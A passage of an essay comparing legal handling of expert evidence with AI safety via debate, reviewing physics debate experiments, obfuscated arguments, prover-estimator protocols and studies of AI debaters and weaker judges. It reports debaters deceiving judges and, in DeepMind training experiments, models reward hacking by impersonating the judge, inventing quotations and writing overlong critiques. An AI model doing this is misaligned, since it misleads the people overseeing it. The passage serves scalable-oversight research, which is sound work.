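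This change is clever because it replaces a concept gap with an information gap. Jurors may never understand epidemiology, but they can assess evidence of what epidemiologists think, such as surveys, textbooks and statements by professional bodies, without knowing the science. In Weeks's case, the Texas appeal court acknowledged that many AIDS experts thought it impossible to transmit HIV through saliva, but it would not treat the matter as settled. Under Cheng's rule, those experts' opinion might well have decided the case.

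Rival experts would still have a reason to misrepresent the consensus, as the same trial shows. Dowell said doctors were uncertain about saliva, while Cameron said most experts agreed that it had transmitted the virus. Claims about what experts believe are easier to check than claims about the virus itself, but someone still has to check them.

Courts that used *Frye* also found it hard to decide whose opinion counts. Lie-detector operators may accept lie detectors when psychologists do not. Dillon cites Cole and Edmond's observation that defining the field narrowly tends to favour the side offering the evidence, while defining it broadly tends to favour the opponent. It is also unclear how many scientists have to agree. If the threshold is 90%, someone injured by a new chemical may lose only because scientists have not yet studied it enough.

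A consensus can also be wrong, and on some questions there is none. The appeal judges in *Daubert* complained of having to settle disputes between respected scientists on matters "where there is no scientific consensus". Cheng's rule is probably an improvement for the many lawsuits where one side's experts are at the fringe of their field. But it is less useful as a model for AI debate, which is meant to help with questions that human experts cannot yet answer.

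### Neutral experts

Federal judges rarely appoint the neutral experts that Hand wanted, in patent cases or any others. In the 1990s the judge in charge of thousands of federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to assess whether the implants caused disease. After two years they reported that they had found no good evidence of a link. Their work was impressive, but few cases could justify the cost of such a panel.

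Steiner-Dillon thinks judges appoint so few experts partly because they overestimate how well they can manage without them. The judges who never asked what an error rate was fit this explanation. Brewer objects that appointing a neutral expert doesn't remove the problem, because a judge who doesn't know the field still has to choose the expert and then decide whether to trust what the expert reports.

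A neutral expert has no client, so jurors don't have to allow for the allegiance that affected the 108 psychologists and psychiatrists. But Brekke's jurors paid more attention when two experts disagreed, and a lone expert's mistakes are easier to miss. Some Australian courts try to combine the benefits of neutral and opposing experts by letting each side keep its own expert and having the two write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. This could spare jurors from working out which disagreements are real and which exist only because the lawyers wanted a dispute.

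### A science manual for judges

Courts can also teach judges some science before a dispute arises. Since 1994 the Federal Judicial Center, which educates American federal judges, has published a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with guides to subjects like statistics, epidemiology and DNA. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, said she read it "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me". Hyde, the Missouri chief justice, did roughly the same with legal research. A neutral manual could give judges and experts some of the common ground that judges and lawyers already have.

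The fourth edition came out at the end of December 2025, almost fifteen years after the third. The Center produced it with the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, and added chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science. Cities and counties were already suing oil companies over the costs of climate change, and the climate chapter became controversial within weeks.

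*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), in the magazine *Eos*, reports that 27 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Center in late January 2026, asking it to remove the ninety-page chapter. They called it advocacy and objected that its authors had consulted no experts who disagreed with them. On 6 February the Center's director replied that it had removed the chapter.

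The National Academies kept the chapter on their website, and West Virginia's attorney general, John McCuskey (2026), promptly complained that their version still carried the Center's name. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that Republican attorneys general and members of Congress then asked the Trump administration to cut the Academies' federal funding, and that in July President Trump ordered officials to look into it. On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down too, pending an independent review. In *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), the National Academies said the review concerned how they had produced the chapter, not whether climate science was valid. The National Academy of Sciences announced in October that the review had begun.

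Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, who wrote the chapter, say that it went through the same peer review by scientists and judges as every other chapter (quoted in Mogensen 2026, *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*). The attorneys general also had an interest in the outcome, since many Republican officials oppose the climate lawsuits. David Faigman, a law school dean, argued that a guide to vaccines would not need to consult people who reject vaccines, which seems a good answer to the complaint about dissenting experts.

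A stronger complaint concerns who wrote the chapter. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, says that more than 40% of the text in its sections on linking extreme weather to climate change came from a 2020 article whose lead author was Michael Burger. Burger also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the oil companies. Pielke is a determined critic of the chapter, but if he is right, judges who turned to it for neutral background would have been unknowingly reading the work of a lawyer connected to one side. This would be a problem even if the science were entirely correct, because a judge who needs the manual cannot check the science.

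Whoever writes a judge's background reading can influence every case that depends on it, so the parties have a strong incentive to fight over its content. Designers of an AI debate who wanted to give the human judge background reading would also have to choose who writes it. Even a judge's endorsement may mean little. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the manual's foreword but told Congress in July that she had not read the climate chapter.

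## Human debates on physics questions

Expert witnesses argue under rules that lawyers and judges have refined over centuries and know how to apply. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried to write rules of argument for debaters and judges who had no shared training. People played the debaters because AI systems could not yet argue well about hard questions. The team ran debates, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, and added a rule to stop each one.

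### The debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain their aim in *Writeup* with the example of hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, lazy or wrong answers that look good will earn as much as right ones. They wanted a procedure that would make honest answers earn more, even though the layperson could not check them.

In each debate, two people who understood a question argued about it before a judge who did not. One had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong answer and could use any trick. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate, and the team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

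The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The bubble doesn't affect the answer, but a dishonest debater can build misleading arguments around it.

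The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but it preferred physics because the puzzles use concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. It dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky did, but none of the debaters could explain why.

Good judges were hard to find. The first judges were crowd workers, who rushed. Clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not judge reliably either. The team later selected careful readers who did not know the physics by accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

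The team gave up statistical comparisons to test new rules faster, so its evidence is mostly its own account of what went wrong. That can show that a trick works, but not how often.

### A rule for every trick

In the earliest debates, debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked a new question. A trial judge can order an evasive witness to answer, but the judges in these debates often could not tell an evasion from a reasonable request for clarification.

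The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote a short argument of two to four claims, so neither could set the terms for the other. Each then objected to parts of the other's argument and could concede or contest the objections to their own. One contested objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round, when the dispute was supposed to be very narrow.

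More problems followed. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list them with the rules that the team wrote in response, including these:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Each claim was true, but together they gave a misleading picture | Debaters could argue about whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer |
| Debaters argued about whether a statement was strictly "true" | The judge decided which of two answers was better |
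| A debater kept steering the debate back to the same point | Choosing the next topic cost part of the debater's score |
| A debater exaggerated how certain a claim was | Scores depended on how accurate the stated probabilities were |
| Debaters disagreed about what the puzzle meant | A third person, who saw only questions about the wording, answered them |

The rule about probabilities addressed debaters' incentive to exaggerate in order to win. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater will say 98%, but a rival who says 99.99% will look more accurate 98 times out of 100.

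### Ambiguous words

Dividing the debate into rounds made ambiguity more damaging, because each round took a few words out of context. In another debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub.

The argument relied on two meanings of "displacement". One is the volume of ice below the waterline, which increases when the air escapes. The other is the volume of ice and air together, which does not. Water spills only if the second volume increases.

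The honest debater had to choose which half of the argument to attack. If they denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone. If they denied that the water would spill, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant the whole iceberg. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

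The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous too. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, which is too short to define every term. Lawyers can be brief because their terms already have agreed definitions, and the other side will notice if someone changes one halfway through. The debaters in the experiment had to establish shared definitions as they argued.

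### Questioning a copy

The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater made a statement, a copy of the debater at that moment would be saved, and the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy would not know which half of the argument was under attack, so it could not choose the meaning that suited the later debate.

Suppose the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If it says no, they attack the claim that the water spills. If it says yes, they attack the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, they can show the judge the contradiction. They can ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show.

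Designers can copy an AI system but not a person, so one proposal for human debates was to use teams of two. One partner would leave the room and later answer questions after seeing the debate only up to the disputed statement. Courts do something similar when they keep witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify, so that witnesses cannot adjust their stories to match other testimony. Lawyers can also confront witnesses with their own earlier statements.

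In the idealised mathematical version of debate, cross-examination lets a limited judge correctly decide a much larger set of problems. Barnes and colleagues also thought it helped in practice, though they expected someone might find an evasive strategy to defeat it.

Pointing out a contradiction works best when a layperson can easily see it. "Only the ice" and "the ice and the air" plainly differ. But in the same puzzle, an iceberg's weight can mean either the force with which it presses down or its mass multiplied by gravity. These differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. A judge who does not know this may think the two answers are equivalent and miss the contradiction.

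### Errors that nobody can find

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that they had no solution.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with an argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true, and exactly one is wrong. Bob knows the answer is false but not which step is wrong, and he can challenge only one. Even if the judge assesses that step perfectly, Bob has a 1% chance of picking the flawed step, so Alice wins 99% of the time. She would win every time if she defended a true answer with 100 correct steps, so training would give her almost no reason to prefer the truth.

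The judge cannot tell these cases apart either. In both, Alice presents a long argument, Bob insists there is a mistake somewhere, and the step he picks turns out to be fine. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 90 of the steps, and debate was meant to avoid that.

People can know that an error exists without being able to find it. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose because it is extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number.

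A judge might learn to distrust arguments like this one, so the physics debates were more worrying. In one, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet as the dishonest debater she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one jet would go farther, and as the honest debater she could not find the flaw in that argument.

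Barnes and Christiano found that, for every physics question they were studying, they could build an argument for a wrong answer whose error even the debater making it could not locate. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, and argues that it implies the answer. The debater then defends both the sub-claim and the implication in the same way. After many repetitions, the error could be almost anywhere in the argument.

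If judges distrusted all long arguments, they would distrust many honest ones too. Experts can argue briefly using their own concepts, but without them they must spell everything out for the layperson. Some of what experts know also comes from long experience with similar problems and is hard to break into steps at all. This difficulty in conveying expertise may be the most important drawback of having no shared training. A lawyer can say "hearsay" to a judge and move on, while a physicist arguing before a layperson may need dozens of steps, any of which could contain an unnoticed error.

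Long arguments also put an honest debater at a disadvantage when the judge is sensibly cautious. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are correct.

### Asking for probabilities instead

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed a game in which Bob does not have to find the error. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice then chooses one for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that sub-claim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can decide.

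Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, with more points for a bigger error, and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. In the last round, Bob's error is the difference between his probability and the judge's decision. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his probability and the probabilities he gives for the smaller claims, so he can lose points for being inconsistent. Alice also gets a starting reward, which is larger on average if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

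In the 100-step example, Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points if the step is true, which happens 99 times out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average she gains nothing unless she knows something about the steps that Bob does not.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove two main results:

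- An honest Alice can expect a positive score against any Bob, if she knows the answers to her own sub-claims and her argument is "stable".
- Whatever a dishonest Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that uses comparable computing power and, on average, keeps her reward low when her answers are wrong. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed it.

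An argument is stable if small doubts about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The 100-step argument is very unstable. If all its steps are true and Bob is now the dishonest one, he can give the same probabilities as before, 99% for each step and zero for the conclusion. Whichever step Alice picks, Bob is wrong by only 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by exposing him. The argument that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because Bob would have to cast serious doubt on many studies to deny the conclusion, and Alice could gain by challenging him on one of them.

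Under these rules, a judge will rarely be fooled by a fragile argument but will also reject fragile arguments that are correct. Barnes was impressed by the proposal's mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the original problem. Judges could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she did not think the protocol solved her physics examples.

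This seems right, although a precise account of which arguments the method can handle is still progress. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise human judgments all being correct. That is reasonable for a question like whether a drug works, where evidence comes from many sources. It is less reassuring for a long plan in which any mistake would be disastrous.

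*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the game in October. Instead of giving probabilities, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, which makes her lose at once, or pick one of her sub-claims at random for the next round. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or misdescribed, so a random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of them. If she had said that 50 papers supported it, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob could object that her argument was too fragile.

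If every paper relied on 99 others, verifying three levels of support would take almost a million checks. With a one-in-four chance of success at each level, about 150 repeated debates would catch a lie 90% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on people's verdicts and uses no knowledge of how they reach them.

In practice, the roles are hard to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without clear improvement, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn from rewards, though they add that small models and short debates probably contributed. They do not consider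 the result a refutation of the theory, but it leaves the theory without experimental support. They also did not test how the method copes with hidden errors. UK AISI's *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to work.

### True evidence that misleads

Dishonest debaters can also mislead with true statements. The physics team noticed that these debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made a series of true claims that led to the wrong answer. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering", and *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for language models that communicate to achieve a goal, draws on their research.

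Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether true statements can mislead language models. They used AI to arrange true fragments from news events into social media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. In one case, the posts described hostages in a Sydney café and gave a count of 13 people. The model reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages, although nothing in the posts said that everyone counted was a hostage. Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five copies took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports.

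The experiment had no opponent to point out the missing link, so it shows how a judge can go wrong but not how a debate would. An opponent could use the physics team's rule to argue that the posts did not support the conclusion. An automated check might also help the judge. Hu and colleagues used a program to check whether any single post directly supported the rumour, and this improved the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

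A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false belief about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The opponent has no reason to object if the verdict is correct. In their mathematical model, a debater slants each statement in the same direction, too slightly for anyone to challenge successfully, and the slants add up over many rounds.

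One proposal is to let the opponent challenge a persistent slant across many statements. In a model of this approach, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose slant is large and persistent enough wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to know what unslanted statements would have looked like, and collecting enough human judgments to find out takes extra work.

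### What evidence law can teach

Courts have long dealt with true but misleading evidence. American prosecutors generally cannot use a defendant's past thefts to argue that he is the sort of person who steals, even if he admits to them, because jurors might give those thefts too much weight. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what someone said outside court to prove that it was true, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who said it. A lawyer who introduces part of a letter may have to accept the rest at the same time, if fairness requires it.

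The rule about letters would be easy to adapt. If a debater quotes half a sentence, the opponent can show the judge the other half, and the judge can see that something was missing without knowing any physics.

A rule against misleading arguments is much harder to enforce, because someone has to know what the evidence supports. When the evidence is a past theft, a trial judge can rely on ordinary knowledge of how people reason. Judges need more than that to assess scientific evidence under *Daubert*, and those in the Florida experiment did not notice a missing control group. In the physics debates, an objection that someone had broken a rule was another claim for the judge to assess. If Bob says that Alice has changed the meaning of "weight" and she denies it, the rule does not help a judge who does not understand the difference between the two meanings.

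Li and colleagues' fragility rule avoids some of this difficulty. Once everyone agrees how the sub-claims combine, Bob can calculate whether an argument is too fragile without knowing whether any sub-claim is true. But the judge still has to confirm that the sub-claims, if true, would establish the conclusion, and may need the missing concepts to do that. Whether breaking an argument into pieces can ever replace understanding it is a theoretical question.

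When the evidence does not settle a court case, the burden of proof determines who loses. An American prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that cannot decide whether the defendant did it should acquit. In the physics debates, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, which put the burden on the objector. Debaters exploited this with obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate and the fragility rule move the burden to whoever makes the argument.

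The burden of proof is probably the most useful thing debate can borrow from the law, because it helps even if the judge cannot tell who has broken a rule. The drawback is that a supervisor who puts the burden on the AI system will reject some true and valuable answers, just as criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones.

But a burden of proof only helps judges who realise that they are unsure. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, for 56 of the 84 combinations of model and news event, the model rated its confidence in its own reading of the posts at 80% or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs.

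## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

After the physics debates, researchers began running debates on questions with known answers and measuring how often the judge chose correctly. Almost all the evidence concerns gaps in information or capability between debaters and judges.

### Judges who have not read the story

Michael and colleagues hid a story from the judge to create an information gap. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge wrote down how likely each answer was to be correct. The judge could then question the debaters or accept a small penalty for another round. Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates, although the debaters had quoted only about 3.5% of the story on average.

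One study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge does not know which answer is wrong. Judges chose correctly in 74% of consultancies.

Michael and colleagues used consultancy, in which the adviser lies half the time, as a worst case of the usual way to train chatbots. In that training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

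Forcing the adviser to lie also makes debate look better by comparison, because an adviser who could choose an answer would usually choose the right one. Some later experiments therefore use "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes is correct.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate the opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of it. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

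Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues ran debates between stronger models about a story the judges could not read. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill at advocacy helps a debater more when the answer it defends is true.

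*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. One of the team said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it was. Even after the team trained a better judge, debate was the only method in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

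### Debaters who also judged

Michael and colleagues also consider inquisitorial courts, whose neutral magistrates avoid most of the usual complaints about opposing lawyers. But designers could use an AI system as the magistrate only if they knew how to reward it directly for seeking the truth, and they are interested in debate because they do not know how. Michael and colleagues think the length of trials matters less when machines do the arguing. They leave open whether a judge who hears two hostile versions of the facts will arrive at the truth.

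Their experiment resembled a court in one way they didn't include in the comparison. The same people served as judges and debaters, and twelve of the nineteen came from New York University's debate team. Everyone learned both roles, saw the right answer after each debate and filled in a form about the debate. Nobody told the judges to punish lying heavily, but they usually ruled against a debater whom the opponent had caught in an obvious lie.

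The judges had experience as debaters, much as judges and lawyers share legal training, though on a smaller scale. This shared experience cannot explain why debate beat consultancy, because the same group judged both. But it may help to explain why the judges did so well, and judges who had never debated might do worse.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic worked on a version of debate designed to create some of this common ground. The judge trains extensively with a fixed group of debaters on questions whose answers the experimenters know, and learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts (Anthropic 2023). Law students, by contrast, learn the law as well as norms of argument. A judge who had practised on short stories would know how to treat an evasive debater but would not have learned the chemistry needed to judge a debate about chemistry.

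### Detective stories and rhetorical tricks

People recruited online judged debates badly in an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of the 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not seen, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers had an AI model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The rewritten speeches relied on the first information the judge had heard, used logical fallacies, added technical-sounding language or were longer.

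These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Each of the four had an estimated effect of between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment does not show which of them work.

The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models and had not pushed any of them the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what a debater might achieve after practising on an AI judge than to the effect of an ordinary long-winded speech. Designers would probably train a debater that way.

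People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so this difference may come from the stories rather than the order. The verdicts were not much better than chance. Unlike the judges in the reading experiment, these people could not question the debaters.

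Participants who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Lawyers learn which kinds of evidence deserve the most weight, and a short checklist might teach laypeople some of this. Liu and colleagues suggest testing such checklists, which researchers have also proposed for courtroom judges.

### Judges who can see everything

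In 2024 Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and problems in mathematics, coding and logic to test whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the hidden-story experiments, and judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question alone. Debate could make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters, or if they were the same model as the debaters.

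People may also resist an argument because they already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims about the disease, such as whether home-made cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The debaters had reference sources, which gave them some information the judges lacked, but the judges could understand every claim.

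Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy was worst for people with mainstream views, who went from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

For their debates on little-known science, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair in three short turns. By design, about half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the general subject.

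In the main debate condition, one of five, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in the consultancy condition it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is real evidence in its favour, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be chance, since each condition had only about a hundred people.

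Judges' confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% of those verdicts were right. A supervisor could rely on these verdicts and set the others aside, but many questions would then go undecided.

Weaker AI models judged the same debates with mixed results. The table shows some of them, with the human judges for comparison.

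| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma's judgments went from mostly correct to about as accurate as guessing.

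### A critic worth checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for mixed results like these. In this May 2026 study, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of it, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the gap between it and the stronger model was in capability, not information. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the strong model defended its own solution with no critic.

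The researchers tested five pairs of models. They scored each judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions, and read samples of its reasoning to see whether it had checked the solution for itself. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had made its own check.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
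|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs but not the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. Because these two differences occurred together, five pairs are too few to show which matters more. The 14-point gain on code shrank to about 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

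The judges that improved behaved like Judge Castel, who looked for the airline precedents himself. They accepted fewer wrong solutions than before and rejected about as many right ones. In the jury experiments, by contrast, opposing experts made jurors doubt both good and bad research.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. A supervisor using this method could save money by asking for one critique and skipping the rebuttals.

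A commenter on the post *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the study tested a grader with some extra support rather than adversarial debate. The objection is fair because the critic could agree with the solution. The critic was more like the neutral expert Learned Hand wanted than like opposing counsel. The study is therefore good evidence for independent second opinions and weaker evidence for adversarial argument.

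Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and concluded that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above some threshold of capability. This fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, who also found that debate could harm much weaker judges. It is awkward for scalable oversight, because the judge's capability limits where debate can help.

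A judge who is too weak for debate might do better if the debaters cooperated. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points worse. Australian courts do something similar when they ask rival experts for a joint report. However, cooperating models may agree on a falsehood, which a zero-sum game discourages.

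### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments use off-the-shelf models that have not been trained against the judge. In a real system, designers would reward debaters for winning, and the debaters would get better at exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training a model against a judge by having the model write up to twenty answers to a coding question and picking the one that did best with the judge. The model then won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, although the test used only ten questions.

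In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained models to debate hard mathematics problems. The same model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model, which was not itself trained, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice and Bob were each rewarded by their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison, the judge assessed Alice's solution without Bob's criticism.

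Alice alone soon learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, she was pretending to be the judge or Bob in about 90% of the solutions. The judge wrote shorter assessments, down from about 3,000 words to 500, and accepted more and more wrong answers. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

With Bob in the game, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model that the team rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%. The difference is small, and it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because in a subject where nobody knows the right answers, the trainers would not see accuracy falling and would not know when to stop training.

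Bob also learned to cheat. When critiques had no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which restored the balance but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues also found that their critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate.

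The team told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objecting, and by the end of training Bob rarely conceded anything. Codes of conduct for lawyers work partly because courts can punish people who break them, whereas Bob faced no penalty for ignoring the instruction.

The team weakened the judge further by taking away its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them even though it could read the solution. Letting Alice reply helped this judge but had made no difference to the stronger one, so rebuttals may help more when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to bluff.

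The most troubling result came from a side experiment. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when trained only to do that, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The DeepMind team suspects that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. Whatever the reason, knowing the answer and getting a weaker judge to accept it were different skills, and debaters need both.

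### Judges who share the debaters' training

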